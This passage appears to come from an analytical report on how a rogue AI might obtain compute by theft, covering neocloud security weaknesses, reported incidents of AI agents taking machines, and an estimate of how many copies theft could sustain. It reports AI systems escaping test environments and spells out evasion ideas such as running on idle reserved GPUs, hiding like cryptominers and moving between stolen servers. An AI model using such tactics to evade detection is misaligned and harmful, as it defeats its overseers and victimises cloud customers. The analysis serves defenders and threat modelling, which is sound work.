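None of these published accounts describes an AI buying or renting compute for its own ends. The agent that scanned DN42 rented large servers, but for its operator's task and with its operator's account. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (October 2026) wrote that AI systems had already broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems, but that a full escape remained hypothetical. The evidence so far therefore gives more reason to watch for theft than for purchases, although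 neither ROME nor OpenAI's agents are known to have used the machines they took to keep themselves running.

### Neoclouds as a target

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence. In a 2026 post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*, he warned that neoclouds have "limited cybersecurity" and that when agents next go rogue, "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". A neocloud would be far more useful to such an AI than scattered home servers, because it has many GPUs in one place with fast connections between them.

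Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt's review, which SemiAnalysis published in August 2026, gives some support to the claim about security. Between April and July, the firm tested 32 clusters from 25 providers and found several that did not properly separate one customer's machines and data from another's. One provider's monitoring system would have let the testers read activity records for all its customers, including banks and a national intelligence agency.

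In the most serious case, the testers found that one customer could run programs on another customer's machines, though they demonstrated this only between two accounts of their own. Many of the weaknesses came from old software or incorrect settings, and the providers had fixed them, or confirmed in writing that they had, before the review appeared. The testers knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.

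These findings show that a takeover might be possible at some neoclouds, but not that an AI could carry one out and keep the machines. The testers were already customers with machines inside the provider's network, whereas an AI would first need an account or another way in. Nanos and colleagues also examined counts of newly disclosed software flaws for signs that AI had transformed cybersecurity, and most of the figures showed no clear change.

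The monitoring data exposed in the review showed that many GPUs were idle. A customer on a reserved contract pays the same whether its GPUs are busy or not, so an intruder who used them only while they were idle would add nothing to the bill. The customer could discover the theft only by checking the usage records.

Some neoclouds are improving their defences. Nebius, for instance, has partnered with the security company CrowdStrike, according to Asianet Newsable. But at the end of November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, listed Lightning AI among several companies that had recently been breached, and reported that two others, Railway and OpenCode, had lost their users' keys. They did not attribute any of these incidents to a rogue AI.

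In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and one that large would give an AI a great many machines without paying for them. However, most ordinary computers lack the memory to run a large model at a useful speed. The AI could use them to send messages or attack websites, but it would still need GPUs somewhere for most of its reasoning.

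### How many copies theft could support

Stolen capacity lasts only until the owner or the provider notices and cuts it off. The AI then has to steal more. If each theft provides enough GPUs for one copy, then on average:

copies running = new thefts per day × days before each theft is cut off

The table applies this to three copies and to the 93 copies that would fit on 750 H100s. The two durations come from the Mexican company and METR. Both thefts involved keys, so the durations are only a rough guide to how long a thief could keep a stolen server.

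| Average time before cut-off | Thefts needed for 3 copies | Thefts needed for 93 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10 or 11 a week | About 326 a week |
| 3 weeks | 1 a week | 31 a week |

If detection is as slow as it was at METR, an AI could keep a few copies running with one successful theft a week. A fleet would need more than four thefts a day, and each would add a victim who might report it. Premise 5 therefore seems false for a few copies, which theft could sustain without any payment, but more plausible for a fleet.

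If an AI hijacked a large cluster all at once, somebody would probably notice quickly. A company that pays $1.62 million a month for 750 GPUs usually has work waiting for them, and its engineers would see jobs fail or slow down. Even one eight-GPU server is hard to share unnoticed, because the trillion-parameter model would fill most of the GPU memory and might leave too little for the owner's model.

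Smaller thefts are easier to miss. *CryptoGuard* (2025), a study of hidden mining on cloud machines, explains that administrators often have to search by hand through large numbers of machines, each running many legitimate programs. The researchers' system first picks out suspicious machines, then searches only those for the mining program. A rogue AI that had found a small model to do its work could exploit the same difficulty.

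When the AI moves from one stolen server to another, copying 500 GB takes about 67 minutes at one gigabit per second, and the transfer appears in the network logs at both ends if anyone keeps them. The AI also needs somewhere to store its files between thefts, or it could lose them when a server's owner wipes the machine.

An AI that is still inside its developer's data centre has fewer of these problems. Its files are already there, and so are thousands of GPUs meant to run AI models. It could lose access as soon as the developer noticed, but OpenAI's experience suggests that noticing can take more than five weeks.

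### Where the evidence appears

A bank would have learned little from these thefts, or from the computing power that Charles Parks obtained by leaving his bills unpaid. The victims, the cloud companies and outside researchers had the useful evidence.

| Case | Value of what was taken | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cloud credentials, 2024 | Up to $46,080 a day (calculated) | Not stated | Cloud logs |
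| METR's key, 2026 | About $600,000 of free credit | Three weeks | Staff noticed the rise in usage |
| Open Ollama server, 2026 | No invoice | About 15 hours | Researchers were observing the server |
| ROME's training servers | Not stated | Intermittent, over several training runs | The cloud company's firewall |

A victim's bill can reveal a theft if the victim pays for each use and checks the charges promptly. The victim's bank might also help, for example by questioning an $82,000 cloud charge to a company that normally pays $180. But the bill does not identify who used the service, and it does not reveal the theft when the victim has free credit, owns the server or pays a fixed price for GPUs that are often idle.

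Security logs cover more of these cases. They can show a login from an unfamiliar place, a program the owner didn't install, or traffic to a machine the owner has never used. Cloud companies and their customers hold these logs, and a financial intelligence unit would not normally receive them.

False alarms are also easier to clear up when the crime is theft, because a compute seller that sees unusual activity on an account can ask the owner about it. METR only had to check whether the extra usage came from one of its own tests.

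The owner's answer doesn't show whether the thief is a person or an AI. Alibaba's firewall flagged ROME's activity, but the researchers could identify the model as the source only by comparing the alerts with its training records. A cloud company that finds an unknown program on a customer's GPUs would have no such records. It could save a copy of the program before switching the machine off, and investigators could then check whether the files include a large AI model and what instructions the model was following.
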